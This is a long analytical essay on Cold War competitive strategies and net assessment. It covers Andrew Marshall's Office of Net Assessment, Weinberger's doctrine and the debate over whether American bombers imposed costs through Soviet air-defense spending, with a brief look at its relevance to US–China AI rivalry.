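# Competitive strategies and net assessment, from the Cold War to US–China rivalry in AI

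## What it means to plan for a long rivalry in peacetime

A competitive strategy is a peacetime plan that uses one side's lasting strengths against a named rival's lasting weaknesses. Planners identify those strengths and weaknesses through net assessment, a long-range comparison of the two sides. Both ideas developed in the United States during the Cold War, largely around Andrew Marshall, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its work for the military. From 1973 Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment. Between 1986 and 1990 the Defense Department tried to make competitive strategies part of its routine planning against the Soviet Union. American strategists have since applied the same ideas to China, and some now apply them to the rivalry over artificial intelligence.

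### How competing differs from preparing to fight

A long rivalry in peacetime has no final battle, so planners can't expect the clear end or the fairly quick test of their plans that a war provides. In a 2023 paper, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, called strategic competition "an enduring condition to be managed, not a problem to be solved". The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, quotes this line in *The U.S. Joint Chiefs New Strategy Paper on Joint Concept for Competing* and welcomes the change from a habit of thinking only about winning wars.

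In peacetime, a state buys weapons, bases them, trains with them and decides which ones to show. The last decision is hard because, as the strategist Thomas Mahnken (2016) points out in *Small States Have Options Too*, revealing a new capability may deter a rival, but hiding it keeps it more useful for a future war. Peacetime actions may also take years to show their effects, compared with hours or months on a battlefield, and the officials who chose them may well have left by then.

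Both sides work within limited budgets, so a planner can try to make a rival spend money on guarding its coast that it would otherwise spend on tanks. But the rival may be able to increase its military budget. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), the economist Thomas Schelling took up an objection from a colleague, Frederic Scherer, who doubted that a country should weigh its enemy's costs at all unless the enemy's military resources were fixed or the aim was economic ruin. Schelling had set out to defend the practice but found it less simple than he had thought. If the enemy government takes the extra money from households and does not much care about them, its armed forces lose nothing, and the cost falls on people outside the contest.

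A rival can copy a move, ignore it, or respond in a different area. Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, suggests planning in three moves: an action, the rival's response, and a counter-action that takes advantage of the response. The planner therefore needs at least a rough idea of the rival's response before acting. Planners can sometimes predict it because states are bureaucracies with preferences and habits, and often do something other than what would serve them best.

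Rivals at peace also share some interests. Schelling gives the example of a device that prevents nuclear accidents or false alarms. The United States should want the Soviet Union to have one, and might even pay for it. Threatening the device could still be useful if the Soviet Union defended it with money it would otherwise spend on weapons aimed at the West. But if the threat made the device too expensive to keep, the Soviet Union would give it up without diverting any money from those weapons, and both countries would be in more danger than before.

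### Net assessment and competitive strategy

A net assessment compares a rival's forces with one's own and examines how the two would interact, whereas an ordinary threat assessment describes only the rival's. Eliot Cohen, who worked for Marshall in the 1980s, defined it as "the appraisal of military balances". Thomas Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, explains that the assessor compares the two sides, looks decades ahead, and diagnoses without prescribing. The Secretary of Defense learns where the two sides differ and which way the balance is moving, but not what to do about it.

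Skypek describes trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios as the four pillars of net assessment, and illustrates them with two invented neighbors, Green and Orange. Over a decade, Green buys combat aircraft but cannot afford precision weapons for them. A count of aircraft shows a steady build-up, but an analyst who follows trends sees that a few years of fast economic growth would let Green buy the missing weapons and could suddenly upset the balance. The analyst would also read Green's air doctrine for signs of a shift from defense to attack, note that Orange is still stronger on land and at sea, and use war games to test how the balance might look in twenty or twenty-five years.

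Doctrine is on that list because it is misleading to count only troops and weapons. In 1940 the Allies had more men and tanks overall than Germany, but France fell in six weeks to an army with better ideas about how to use what it had.

A government can use such a diagnosis to develop a competitive strategy. Caspar Weinberger, Secretary of Defense under Ronald Reagan, described this in 1987 as "aligning enduring American strengths against enduring Soviet weaknesses". "Enduring" matters because it makes little sense to design a fleet around a weakness that the rival can repair in two years. Weinberger's example was hunting submarines. The United States was good at acoustics and signal processing and had bases close to Soviet waters, so it put more money into finding Soviet submarines. By his account, the Soviet Union spent disproportionately to protect them and designed its fleet to defend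 the seas near home instead of threatening the American coast.

*Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition* (Ekman 2014), a study by an Air Force colonel frustrated that people used "competition", "competitive strategy" and "cost imposition" interchangeably, places these ideas on a scale. At one end, a state doesn't contest its rival's strength, much as 28 countries rely on American nuclear weapons for protection instead of having their own. Further along, it competes at the usual cost, or more efficiently, for example with better-trained pilots. Ekman thinks most military rivalries stay in this middle range. A competitive strategy goes further, because the state chooses contests in which it has a built-in advantage. Cost imposition is at the far end, the rare best case in which the rival also suffers the greater hardship.

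### Cost imposition and denial

Imposing costs means acting so that the rival's response costs or hurts it more than your action cost you. Denial means preventing the rival from gaining a capability or achieving an aim, regardless of what either side spends.

Suppose two cafés are on opposite sides of a street. The owner of one lives upstairs and can stay open until midnight for little more than the price of the electricity. The other belongs to a chain, which would have to pay a night shift. If the owner stays open late and the chain does the same to keep its customers, the owner has imposed a cost on the chain. If the owner instead rents the only strip of pavement where the chain could have put a terrace, that is denial, because the chain can't have a terrace, even if it has spent nothing.

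Opening late can fail in two ways that also matter for the Cold War. The chain may keep closing at six, or it may already have been planning a night shift, in which case the owner caused none of the expense. Strategists call what a rival would have spent anyway its counterfactual spending, and they have to subtract it from what the rival actually spent before they can claim to have imposed any costs.

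A single exchange can also involve both denial and cost imposition. People used to ask Schelling whether he would pay a hundred dollars for a nylon vest to stop a five-cent bullet, as though the 2,000-to-1 price ratio settled the matter. He answered that of course he would, if he treasured his life, and that the sensible question is whether his enemy should buy the bullet, knowing about the vest. If vests are cheap, the enemy has wasted five cents, but if they are expensive, the enemy has made a splendid investment without hurting anyone. The person who buys an expensive vest denies the enemy a kill but spends far more than the enemy does.

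All this makes cost imposition easy to claim and hard to demonstrate. Ekman came to the subject after an argument in the Pentagon over two fighter programs, one of which was plainly better value. A colleague from the policy staff argued that the weaker program would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman gave way, unable to answer a claim he did not understand.

The evidence from older cases is not much stronger. Britain gained an advantage at sea over Germany before 1914, but whether it gained one in cost is much less clear. Some historians credit it with a victory of this kind because the new battleship *Dreadnought* made existing fleets obsolete, and Germany had to halt its shipbuilding and rework the Kiel Canal to fit the larger ships. But Britain had the largest of the obsolete fleets. The Royal Navy retired 150 ships and bought replacements that cost up to 30 percent more than the previous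 class. At least one assessment that Ekman cites found that the two countries devoted equivalent resources to the race. Later claims about Soviet air defenses raise the same difficulty in comparing costs.

### Mahnken's four families

The usual way of sorting competitive strategies comes from Mahnken, who once worked in the Office of Net Assessment and credits the scheme to another strategist, Bradford A. Lee. There are four families:

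- Denial, which seeks to stop a rival from turning military means into political gains. Taiwan, with a strait between it and the mainland, could harden itself against Chinese coercion if it invested in the right capabilities.
- Cost imposition, which seeks to convince the rival's leaders that carrying on is too expensive, or to steer their effort into things that are wasteful or harmless. American stealth aircraft are one of Mahnken's Cold War examples.
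- Attacking the rival's strategy, which means inducing it to act in self-defeating ways. In the 1970s and 1980s the US Army and Air Force developed AirLand Battle, a doctrine for striking Soviet forces deep behind the front as well as at it. Soviet commanders relied on carefully choreographed operations, and the doctrine aimed to shake their leaders' confidence that the choreography would hold.
- Attacking the rival's political system, which means exploiting factions inside it. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defense program announced in 1983, set off a debate among Soviet leaders. Mahnken, drawing on David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand*, suggests that those who wanted a high-technology race in space weapons won the argument at first and then lost their standing when they could not produce the weapons.

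Mahnken says the families are distinct but not mutually exclusive, and his two texts on them classify some cases differently. His 2017 paper treats AirLand Battle as an attack on strategy and the Strategic Defense Initiative as an attack on a political system, but a year earlier he had listed both under cost imposition. His test for denial also involves cost, since the defender must show that an aggressor cannot succeed "at an acceptable cost".

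The distinction matters because the labels call for different evidence. To show that missile defense drained the Soviet budget, a historian needs spending figures and an estimate of what Moscow would have spent without it. To show that it split the leadership, the historian needs records of who argued what. A program could do one and not the other, and people who say that it "worked" often don't say which they mean.

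### The Soviet rival and the Pentagon's budget

The doctrine grew out of the Soviet Union's advantage in conventional forces. In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower relied on "massive retaliation", the threat to answer a Soviet invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons. According to the History News Network, the threat lost its credibility once the Soviet Union could strike back at the United States. The nuclear stalemate made conventional forces more important, and the Soviet Union had larger ones, especially in Central Europe, where its Warsaw Pact alliance faced NATO. In the decade before the 1986 initiative, by the figures Ekman uses, Soviet military spending was 50 percent higher than American spending, and the Soviet Union was closing the gap in quality as well. The United States and its allies had larger economies and still had better technology. Matching the Soviet Union tank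 for tank would have meant competing where it was strongest, so moving the competition to fields where wealth and engineering counted for more had an obvious appeal.

Anyone planning for a long rivalry had to get the plan through the Pentagon's budget process. Each year the military services propose what they want to buy over the next five years, the Secretary of Defense's staff reviews and changes the proposals, and the result goes to Congress as part of the President's budget request. Robert McNamara introduced the system in 1961 to centralize decisions, and Melvin Laird returned some of the initiative to the services in 1969. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (2022) describes it as both a deliberative way of deciding who gets what and "a venue for institutional politics". A competitive strategy might look fifteen or twenty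 years ahead and favor one service's weapons over another's, which made it a poor fit for a process built on each service's own five-year proposals.

Whether the doctrine worked against the Soviet Union depends partly on what it was for. Frank Carlucci, Weinberger's successor, said the aim was to get the most from American money and influence how Moscow spent its own, not to bankrupt the Soviet Union. Mahnken would judge such a strategy by the costs it imposes relative to its own expense, by whether it widens one side's options and narrows the other's, and by which side sets the pace. The Soviet collapse in 1991 does not show whether the strategy met any of these tests, and Ekman concedes that the contest "may or may not have validated" the theory.

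The United States has limited China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, and some of the arguments for doing so closely resemble Weinberger's. But the doctrine may not fit AI. *Surviving and Shaping Long-Term Competitions*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that recommends net assessment for thinking about AI, would reserve competitive strategies for opponents who cannot be won over and whose weaknesses are lasting and predictable. It warns that knowledge of a rival's habits may soon go out of date if the rival adapts quickly. The Soviet Union, with its settled bureaucracies, was a good target by that standard, but China is a much less obvious one in AI, because the technology changes within months and could endanger both countries.

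## How Andrew Marshall built net assessment, 1969–1985

Andrew Marshall's work at RAND in the 1960s contributed a lot to the picture of the Soviet Union as a set of settled bureaucracies. Marshall disagreed with a common view at the time, that Soviet forces had developed through action and reaction, with each superpower studying the other's new weapons and responding rationally. He also thought this view led to poor planning. If every American purchase answered a Soviet strength, the Pentagon had little reason to look for Soviet weaknesses.

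### Soviet habits

Marshall's alternative came first from research on large organizations. In *Organizations* (1958), Herbert Simon and James March argued that decision-makers lack the information and reasoning capacity to find the best option, so they tend to accept one that meets a target. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), March and Richard Cyert described a company's behavior as the outcome of conflicts between the groups inside it. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a study of Marshall's early career, reports that he later named the 1963 book as the greatest influence on his understanding of organizations.

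In July 1963 Marshall and a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, applied this thinking to the growth of Soviet forces between 1946 and 1961. They concluded that decisions inside a bureaucracy, rather than the calculations of a few leaders, had shaped those forces. According to Balzer (2024), they found that the German invasion had left the Soviet Union inclined to spend heavily on defending its own airspace and on nuclear weapons for nearby theaters of war. Soviet air defense was a separate service with a leading place among the armed forces. The army, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, did not share the US Air Force's interest in striking another continent.

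Some of this is consistent with the action-reaction view. The United States had a large force of nuclear bombers, so a rational opponent might also have spent heavily on air defense. The missiles are somewhat better evidence against that view, because a planner who was simply responding to American forces would have wanted weapons that could reach the United States. However, he also had closer targets at American bases in Europe.

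In 1967 a Pentagon official, Ivan Selin, asked Marshall how to forecast Soviet reactions to changes in American forces. Marshall had by then developed four propositions about how the Soviet Union arrived at its forces:

- The interests of the separate parts of the military have a strong influence on a country's forces.
- Soviet secrecy makes this influence stronger than it usually is in the West.
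- Parts of the Soviet military try to keep their shares of the budget, and fairly often succeed.
- The mechanics of budgeting affect which forces a country ends up with.

A forecaster who accepted all four would expect next year's Soviet forces to look much like this year's and the money to be divided in much the same way. His forecast would be poor if a new leader overrode the services.

Marshall's other source was the study of business strategy. In 1965 he visited Harvard Business School to meet Joseph Bower and C. Roland Christensen. From Christensen, one of the founders of the field, he took the idea that a large organization needs a strategy for competing. James Schlesinger, an economist who had become a close friend at RAND, worked with him on replacing the rational model of Soviet behavior. When Schlesinger left for a government post in January 1969, Marshall took over as RAND's director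 of strategic studies and began to write down what an American strategy for a long competition might look like.

### The 1972 report

The result was *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*, RAND report R-862-PR, which Marshall published for the Air Force in April 1972. Its summary (available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*, 1972) opens with two premises. The first is that the United States was in a long strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union and would stay in it whatever the outcome of the arms-control talks then under way. The second is that the competition was essentially unavoidable, although arms agreements could change its character somewhat and American conduct could change it more.

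From these premises Marshall concluded that the United States should assess the main features of the competition, decide on its goals, and devise a strategy. The possible goals included deterring attacks on the United States and its allies, keeping the arms race stable, making accidental war less likely, spending American money more efficiently, and making it harder for the Soviet Union to stay competitive. Marshall expected these goals to conflict and did not rank them.

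Both sides had resources that were fixed in the short run, and internal procedures that slowed and diluted any response to the other's moves. American planners had grown used to insuring against every possible Soviet development, even unlikely ones. With a fixed budget, that would leave too little for the likely dangers, or for moves that would make existing Soviet problems worse.

Research was an obvious place to start saving money. The United States had tried to lead in every technology it considered important, but the Soviet Union was closing the gap, and the United States had to choose fewer. Marshall wanted to know how the cost of leading in a field compared with the cost of following, and in which fields the United States could most safely let the Soviet Union go first. In other fields, it could probably push the Soviet Union into spending more, leaving less for weapons that threatened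 Americans. This was the outline of a competitive strategy, more than a decade before the Pentagon adopted the term.

Marshall's sharpest example concerned weapons that can destroy hardened targets, such as missile silos and underground command posts. He argued that a good competitor does not give up such weapons in the hope that an opponent who is developing them will follow. The side that gives them up may have to buy expensive protection, or scrap the threatened system and lose what it invested, while its opponent has to do neither.

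But arms controllers had a reason for that restraint. If each side can destroy the other's missiles in their silos, each has a motive to fire first in a crisis. Marshall knew this danger well from serving in 1961 on a panel under Thomas Schelling that studied how to prevent accidental war. The panel's recommendations included forces secure enough to survive the first moments of an attack. Marshall's report includes stability among the goals, but its silo example deals only with efficiency. A reader who cared most about stability could accept both of his premises and still reject his advice.

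The report ends by proposing better methods. Marshall wanted games in which players build up both sides' forces over time under realistic limits, and Bayesian statistics to weigh dangers by their probability instead of assuming the worst. He also wanted intelligence estimates that accounted for Soviet bureaucratic conflicts, and better net assessments to track how the United States was doing.

Part of the report is advocacy. Marshall says analysts should check his premises, but he also proposes developing a public case that the competition is unavoidable. The first benefit he lists is that the framework would help rebut critics who opposed weapons programs in the name of arms-race stability. The report was for the Air Force, which wanted some of those programs. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but the people who were supposed to test its premises had an interest in the result.

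### An office with two founding dates

By the time RAND published the report, Marshall was working full-time in Washington. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, had recruited him as a consultant in 1969 to look at the intelligence reaching the White House. In 1970 Marshall wrote most of what he later considered his first national net assessment. It found that the government lacked important information on subjects such as Soviet logistics and combat readiness, and had no suitable way to judge how American and Soviet forces would perform against each other.

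Nixon's intelligence reform of November 1971 created a Net Assessment Group on the staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign-policy and defense committee. Marshall had drafted the order, but someone else had added the paragraph about the group without telling him. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, saw the group as a grab for power by Kissinger. On December 6, 1971, Laird created a competing post in the Pentagon, director of net assessment, but left it empty. Marshall took the job with the White House group.

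Little happened for over a year. According to the memos in Kissinger and Marshall (1973), *Program for National Net Assessment*, Marshall's group proposed its first studies in August 1972, and Laird objected, partly because no one had a well-understood method for doing them. In March 1973 Marshall advised Kissinger to drop the effort if it could not get going within a couple of months. One option he offered was to have several agencies write a paper defining net assessment. He doubted it would produce much of value and called it "a ploy to get the major players materially involved". Kissinger ordered the paper three weeks later.

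The paper defined the job of net assessment as "diagnosis" and endorsed the analytical methods already in use, so it did little to meet Laird's objection. Kissinger announced in *National Security Decision Memorandum 224* that the President had approved its recommendations. Laird had left office by then, and in July 1973 Schlesinger became Secretary of Defense and began asking Marshall to move to the Pentagon. On September 1 Kissinger (1973) used *National Security Study Memorandum 186* to assign the Defense Department the first national assessment, a comparison of what the two countries paid for similar forces and what they got for the money, beginning with ground forces. Schlesinger negotiated the transfer of Marshall's small staff, and on October 18, 1973 Marshall became director of the Office of Net Assessment. He held the job until 2015, ten years before the office closed.

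Other sources give different dates for when Marshall began running the Pentagon office. The Heritage Foundation's *The Competitive Strategies Concept* gives 1972, when he was running the White House group. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review written for the Pentagon, gives 1974, which is too late. Schutte's day-by-day account is the best supported because it draws on the 1971 directive and a memo Marshall sent Schlesinger five days before he started. The post therefore dates from December 1971, and the working office from October 1973.

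### Comparing two navies

In a September 1973 order, Kissinger asked for the state of the competition, its trends, each side's areas of advantage, and the resulting problems and opportunities. Marshall never turned this into a fixed procedure, but in outline an assessor chooses an area of competition, compares forces and doctrine, looks for asymmetries and trends, tries to see the balance as the opponent does, and states what remains uncertain.

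Marshall covered most of this in February 1974 in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (Marshall, 1974), a nine-page memo to Rear Admiral Harry Train, who had prepared the assessment. He agreed with Train's general message but warned that a moderately sophisticated critic could partly discredit Train's measures. The naval balance mattered because Schlesinger thought about American defense in terms of three balances: nuclear forces, Central Europe and the navies. A month later, his *Annual Defense Department Report, FY 1975* (Schlesinger, 1974) gave Congress a section on each.

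Choosing the area meant deciding what the US Navy was supposed to do. Officers spoke of "sea control", but Marshall asked which seas, and for what purpose. Early in a war, the United States could not hope to control the Barents Sea, and buying ships to try would probably be a mistake. It did have to protect shipping lanes, defend forces on their way overseas and land them, and keep Soviet ships off the sea. Air Force fighters in Iceland and Norway could do some of this work by shooting down Soviet bombers before they came within range of American ships, so comparing fleets alone would make the threat look worse than it was.

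Train's charts compared the two sides by counting their "offensive platforms." An American aircraft carrier counted the same as a Soviet missile ship or a single bomber carrying a missile, while submarines armed with torpedoes did not count. In one chart, the balance shifted dramatically toward the United States once the US Navy introduced Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall was suspicious. He wondered why the Navy had not done this before if it was so easy, and whether the Soviet Union would let it happen without responding.

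He suggested plotting how many tons of explosives each side could deliver at each distance from its ships and aircraft. A missile's curve would drop suddenly at its maximum range, while a carrier aircraft's would slope down gently, because the aircraft can carry fewer bombs and more fuel to fly farther. He wasn't sure this would work either, but at least it compared what the weapons could do.

The main asymmetry was that the two navies had different jobs. The United States had to use the sea, while the Soviet Union only had to stop it from doing so, and had designed its fleet for this easier role. An American fleet equal to the Soviet one might therefore be too weak for its purposes. An ordinary comparison of size would not show this, which is the memo's best argument for doing a net assessment at all.

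Marshall accepted that the American fleet had shrunk relative to the Soviet one. But he saw little support for the conclusion that the Soviet Union had caught up, because the charts showed only the direction of change, not where either side stood. He also questioned Train's statement that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States. Between 1968 and 1972, a bad period for the US Navy, American yards had produced 1,513,000 tons of warships and support ships, against 511,000 tons for the Soviet Union. However, these figures don't measure how much Soviet yards could have produced if Moscow had ordered more.

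Marshall then tried to look at a naval war from the Soviet side. The charts treated carriers and missile ships as the only American targets, but a Soviet commander would surely also attack supply and landing ships. American intelligence on Soviet supplies in Europe suggested that Moscow was planning for a war of a few weeks, in which American convoys might arrive too late to matter. Marshall also asked whether the Soviet Union would stop after sinking every American carrier, knowing America's industrial strength and what had happened to Japan in the Second World War.

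Nobody knew how reliable the weapons were or how well either side's organizations would use them. Marshall warned that people who plan against an enemy's capabilities tend to include some it doesn't have, such as perfect intelligence or a completely united leadership.

In the memo, Marshall did not judge who was ahead, but he recommended a family of anti-ship weapons that would use the American lead in computers, electro-optics and lasers. This went beyond the diagnosis that his office was supposed to provide.

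### How it differed from systems analysis

Robert McNamara had filled the Pentagon with systems analysts in the 1960s, many of them from RAND. A systems analyst takes a fixed job, such as destroying a certain set of targets, and compares the cost and effect of different weapons that could do it. This is a good way to choose between two aircraft, but Marshall complained that it encouraged people to start with the wrong question. In a long competition, buying an aircraft is one move in a series, so analysts should first ask how the Soviet Union would respond and whether that would leave the United States better off.

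He also objected to the opponent the analysts imagined. In a letter to Schlesinger in August 1973, he wrote that their methods dated from the 1950s, when the United States was like "a rich man countering the activities of a poor man". He said the analysts dealt with "largely fictional opponents". If they didn't know whether the Soviet Union had a problem in some area, they assumed it had none. If they didn't know how it would fight, they assumed it would fight like Americans or make the best possible use of its weapons.

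The naval memo shows how this could distort a budget. Analysts in the 1960s had liked to study a war fought purely at sea, in which nobody bombed the enemy's ports and the US Navy fought alone. In this scenario, American ships tended to win the fleet battles but suffer losses to submarines, so the analysis favored buying more anti-submarine forces. Marshall thought other wars were more plausible, such as a short one in Europe or a limited one in the Persian Gulf. Those called for more numerous and flexible offensive forces, and extra anti-submarine forces would not help much.

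But the two approaches overlapped. In 1961 Marshall and Loftus had worked on a study for the CIA of how systems analysis might improve estimates of future Soviet forces. In the 1973 letter Marshall conceded that net assessment was "not that distinctive in terms of methodologies". Net assessors could run the same war games and use the same cost figures as systems analysts. They differed mostly in the questions they chose and in their effort to study the actual Soviet Union, though a good systems analyst could have made that effort too. The 1968 Navy study of anti-submarine forces compared spending on escorts with spending on the ships they protected and, as Marshall remembered it, concluded that the Navy should buy more of the protected ships.

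### Can anyone check the results?

Laird was right that there was no agreed method, though the complaint may also have been convenient for him. In a memo of April 1972, Marshall wrote that the methods were "not well developed" and that the first assessments would be "crude, tentative, and controversial". The agencies' 1973 paper did not supply a method either. That same year, Marshall described some of the assessments that others in the Pentagon had produced as good and some as bad. Quality would be expected to vary in this way if it depended mainly on who did the work.

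Analysts also disagreed about how to study a long competition. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) describes two schools of thought. One applied business planning to military rivalry, as Marshall had, and the other used more traditional economics.

Secrecy makes the office's record difficult to judge. The 1972 report stayed classified until 2010, and the papers by Marshall and Loftus on Soviet decision-making were still secret when Schutte wrote in 2015. Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, two of Marshall's former staff, suggest in their biography of him that the best available view of net assessment in practice comes from work his protégés did outside the office. *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a critical review of the book in The National Interest, agrees that this is a sensible way to judge his influence. But the protégés' published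 work gives little evidence of whether the secret assessments were right.

The same review accuses Marshall of consistently hedging. It cites his 1999 admission that analysts still had no framework for measuring the effects of information warfare, after almost twenty years of studying how technology was changing war. That seems a little unfair, because admitting ignorance is part of an assessor's job. Still, a hedged forecast is hard to prove wrong, especially when it looks twenty years ahead and its readers can act to prevent what it predicts. If Train's assessment had persuaded the Navy to buy better missiles, no one could later have said whether the warning was correct.

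By Andre's account, Marshall saw the competition with the Soviet Union as essentially endless, but it ended nineteen years after his report. He also worried that Soviet military spending was growing without taking a larger share of the economy, and that the United States would fall behind if this continued. He based this worry on CIA estimates of that share, which analysts disputed for years.

Marshall answered doubts about method by saying that the most productive resource for a net assessment was "sustained hard intellectual effort". He expected the work to take time, and he wanted leaders to learn from it whether they had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse and what was causing it. On this view, a fixed procedure could do harm, much as the standard war at sea had led the Navy toward the wrong ships.

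This is a reasonable defense of working without a formula, and the naval memo supports it, since its best points came from asking questions that Train's charts had left out. It answers the complaint about forecasts less well, because an office can write down dated predictions and score them years later without publishing them. Outsiders can most easily test narrow claims, such as Marshall and Loftus's view that the Soviet Union had a lasting habit of overspending on air defense, which became part of the case for American bombers.

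## Bombers and the cost of Soviet air defense

The usual example of a competitive strategy that worked is the American bomber. Marshall argued in a conversation that the Heritage Foundation reported in 1989 that the United States had spent three decades adding planes, from the B-52 through the B-1B to the radar-evading B-2, as well as cruise missiles. This, he said, had forced Moscow to invest heavily in anti-aircraft missiles and other purely defensive weapons, which were expensive and threatened Americans less than additional tanks or ballistic missiles would have.

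This is right only if American bombers caused a good part of Soviet spending on air defense and the money would otherwise have gone to something more dangerous, both of which are hard to show.

### How bombers made defense expensive

Geography favored the attacker. American bombers could fly from bases at home and abroad and needed only one gap in the defenses, while the Soviet Union had about 12,000 miles of border to watch.

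New bombers and tactics also made old defenses obsolete. Ground radar can't detect anything below the horizon, so an aircraft that flies low stays hidden until it is close. Balzer (2024) writes in *Knowing Your Enemy* that the Soviet Union spent heavily on defenses against low-flying aircraft in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Accurate, low-flying cruise missiles followed, and then stealth aircraft, which radar could detect only at much shorter distances. Each time, the Soviet Union had to buy new equipment or leave a gap in its defenses. By Ekman's count, it fielded more than 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, tens of thousands of anti-aircraft guns and at least 15 major types of aircraft, many of which could do little except intercept bombers.

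Ekman worries that historians often recognize such successes only afterwards, without evidence that anyone planned them. For the later bombers, at least, officials stated the aim in advance. In January 1966 Robert McNamara justified buying bombers partly by the cost they would impose on the Soviet Union. In December 1974 Schlesinger told President Ford that the B-1 would "force large air defense expenditures" and so draw money from Soviet programs that worried him more. Two months later he wrote much the same about cruise missiles in his annual report. But the B-47 and the B-52, which entered service in the 1950s, were bought so that the United States could destroy the Soviet Union in a nuclear war, and any air defense they provoked was a by-product.

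McNamara was also an inconsistent advocate. He stopped work on a terrain-hugging bomber because he expected the Soviet Union to match American restraint. He called Soviet defensive efforts "the greatest single military error in the world", an error that a planner who thought like Marshall would have wanted to encourage.

### Why Moscow was ready to spend

Marshall and Loftus traced the Soviet interest in air defense to the German invasion of 1941 and to the standing of the air defense service. Balzer adds the German air raids on Moscow, which left a lasting impression on Soviet leaders. They also spent 1 to 2 percent of Soviet economic output on a network of underground command centers, so their concern with surviving an attack went well beyond bombers.

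The separate service mattered because it turned the fear into a permanent claim on the budget. In the United States, air defense competed for money within an Air Force that gave priority to bombers and an Army that gave priority to land war. The Soviet service was run by generals whose importance depended on the threat from the air, and no one above them in the service would have preferred to spend the money on something else.

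By July 1961, when American intelligence agencies produced *Sino-Soviet Air Defense Capabilities Through Mid-1966* (1961), the Soviet Union had already deployed missile sites extensively and was giving the mission high priority. Published estimates of the spending agree that it was large, but they measure different things:

- From 1945 to the early 1960s, the Soviet Union spent more on air defense than on strategic offensive forces. This comes from the historian Steven Zaloga, by way of an earlier essay by Balzer, The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy*.
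- In the late 1960s, the Soviet effort in strategic defense was larger than the American one, both in absolute terms and as a share of the military budget. This was the judgment of *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, an American intelligence estimate that looked ahead to mid-1969 and also covered defenses against missiles.
- Between 1967 and 1977, spending on the air defense service grew more slowly than Soviet defense spending as a whole, so its share fell. Most of the growth went to interceptor aircraft. These are the findings of the CIA's *Estimated Soviet Defense Spending Trends and Prospects*.
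- Throughout the Cold War, Moscow never let air defense fall below 15 percent of military spending, according to the same Strategy Bridge essay, which cites Peter Westwick's history of stealth aircraft. On the CIA's total for 1977, 15 percent would be at least 8 billion rubles.
- Weinberger put the cost of Soviet surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion.

The comparison with American spending is weaker evidence of a peculiar Soviet habit than it seems, because the United States had much less to defend against. In 1955 American analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it never built such a force. Even a rational Soviet planner would therefore have spent more on air defense than his American counterpart.

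### Measuring an imposed cost

Andre reports that Marshall's standard was to achieve American goals at less cost than the Soviet Union would incur in achieving its own. Testing a particular claim requires a narrower measure, the cost-exchange ratio, which is what the rival spends in response divided by what the first side spent to provoke it. A ratio above 1 means the rival spent more.

But the same sum can burden one country more than another. Ekman therefore looks for a "hardship differential", meaning that the rival suffers more than the side that moved first. His idea of hardship includes losses that don't appear as new spending, such as existing weapons that become useless. The hardship ratio is a cruder, purely financial version of this idea. It is the share of its budget that the rival spends, divided by the share that the first side spends.

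Both ratios depend heavily on subtracting counterfactual spending, the money the rival would have spent anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, one side has a budget of 300 and spends 10 of it on bombers, while its rival has a budget of 250 and spends 15 on air defense.

| Spending that counts | Cost-exchange ratio | Hardship ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 of the rival's spending, against 10 | 15 ÷ 10 = 1.5 | (15 ÷ 250) ÷ (10 ÷ 300) = 1.8 |
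| Only 6, because the rival would have spent 9 anyway, against 10 | 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6 | (6 ÷ 250) ÷ (10 ÷ 300) = 0.72 |
| The rival's extra 6, against an extra 4 by the first side | 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 | (6 ÷ 250) ÷ (4 ÷ 300) = 1.8 |

Once we subtract the air defense spending the rival had already planned, the first side has spent 10 to make its rival spend an extra 6. Leaving out that subtraction makes the bombers look like a bargain. In this example, the rival suffers the greater hardship only if it had planned to spend less than about 6.7 on air defense before the bombers appeared.

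The last row applies the same correction to the side that bought the bombers. If it would have spent 6 on them anyway, for ordinary military reasons, then it spent only the other 4 to impose costs, and the ratios go back up. They return to exactly 1.5 and 1.8 only because of the numbers chosen. What Washington would have done otherwise matters as much as what Moscow would have done, though people who argue about the Soviet case usually discuss Moscow.

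Schelling would object to reading too much into either ratio. He wrote that unless two countries have similar economies, there is no reason to think that 1 percent of one side's output is equivalent to 1 percent of the other's. The important measure is what each side gave up. Ekman gives the example of the fleet that Germany began building around 1900 to deter Britain. Without it, Germany could have raised two more army corps. The fleet hardly mattered in the First World War, but the extra troops might have.

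### How much did the bombers cause?

Ekman compared Weinberger's figure of $120 billion for Soviet missiles with what the United States had spent buying bombers and refueling tankers, from the B-47 to the B-2. He put the American total at about $128 billion in 1987 dollars. The resulting cost-exchange ratio of 0.94 is slightly unfavorable to the United States, even before subtracting what Moscow would have spent anyway.

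Both sums are incomplete. Weinberger's leaves out interceptors, radars and guns. Ekman's leaves out upgrades, crews, bases and fuel, but includes the B-2, which entered service only after the Soviet Union collapsed. If all the costs were counted, the ratio could be well above or well below 1. Ekman calls the case "a qualified success" pending better evidence, and quotes Mahnken's 2012 remark that "there has been no detailed case study of this interaction".

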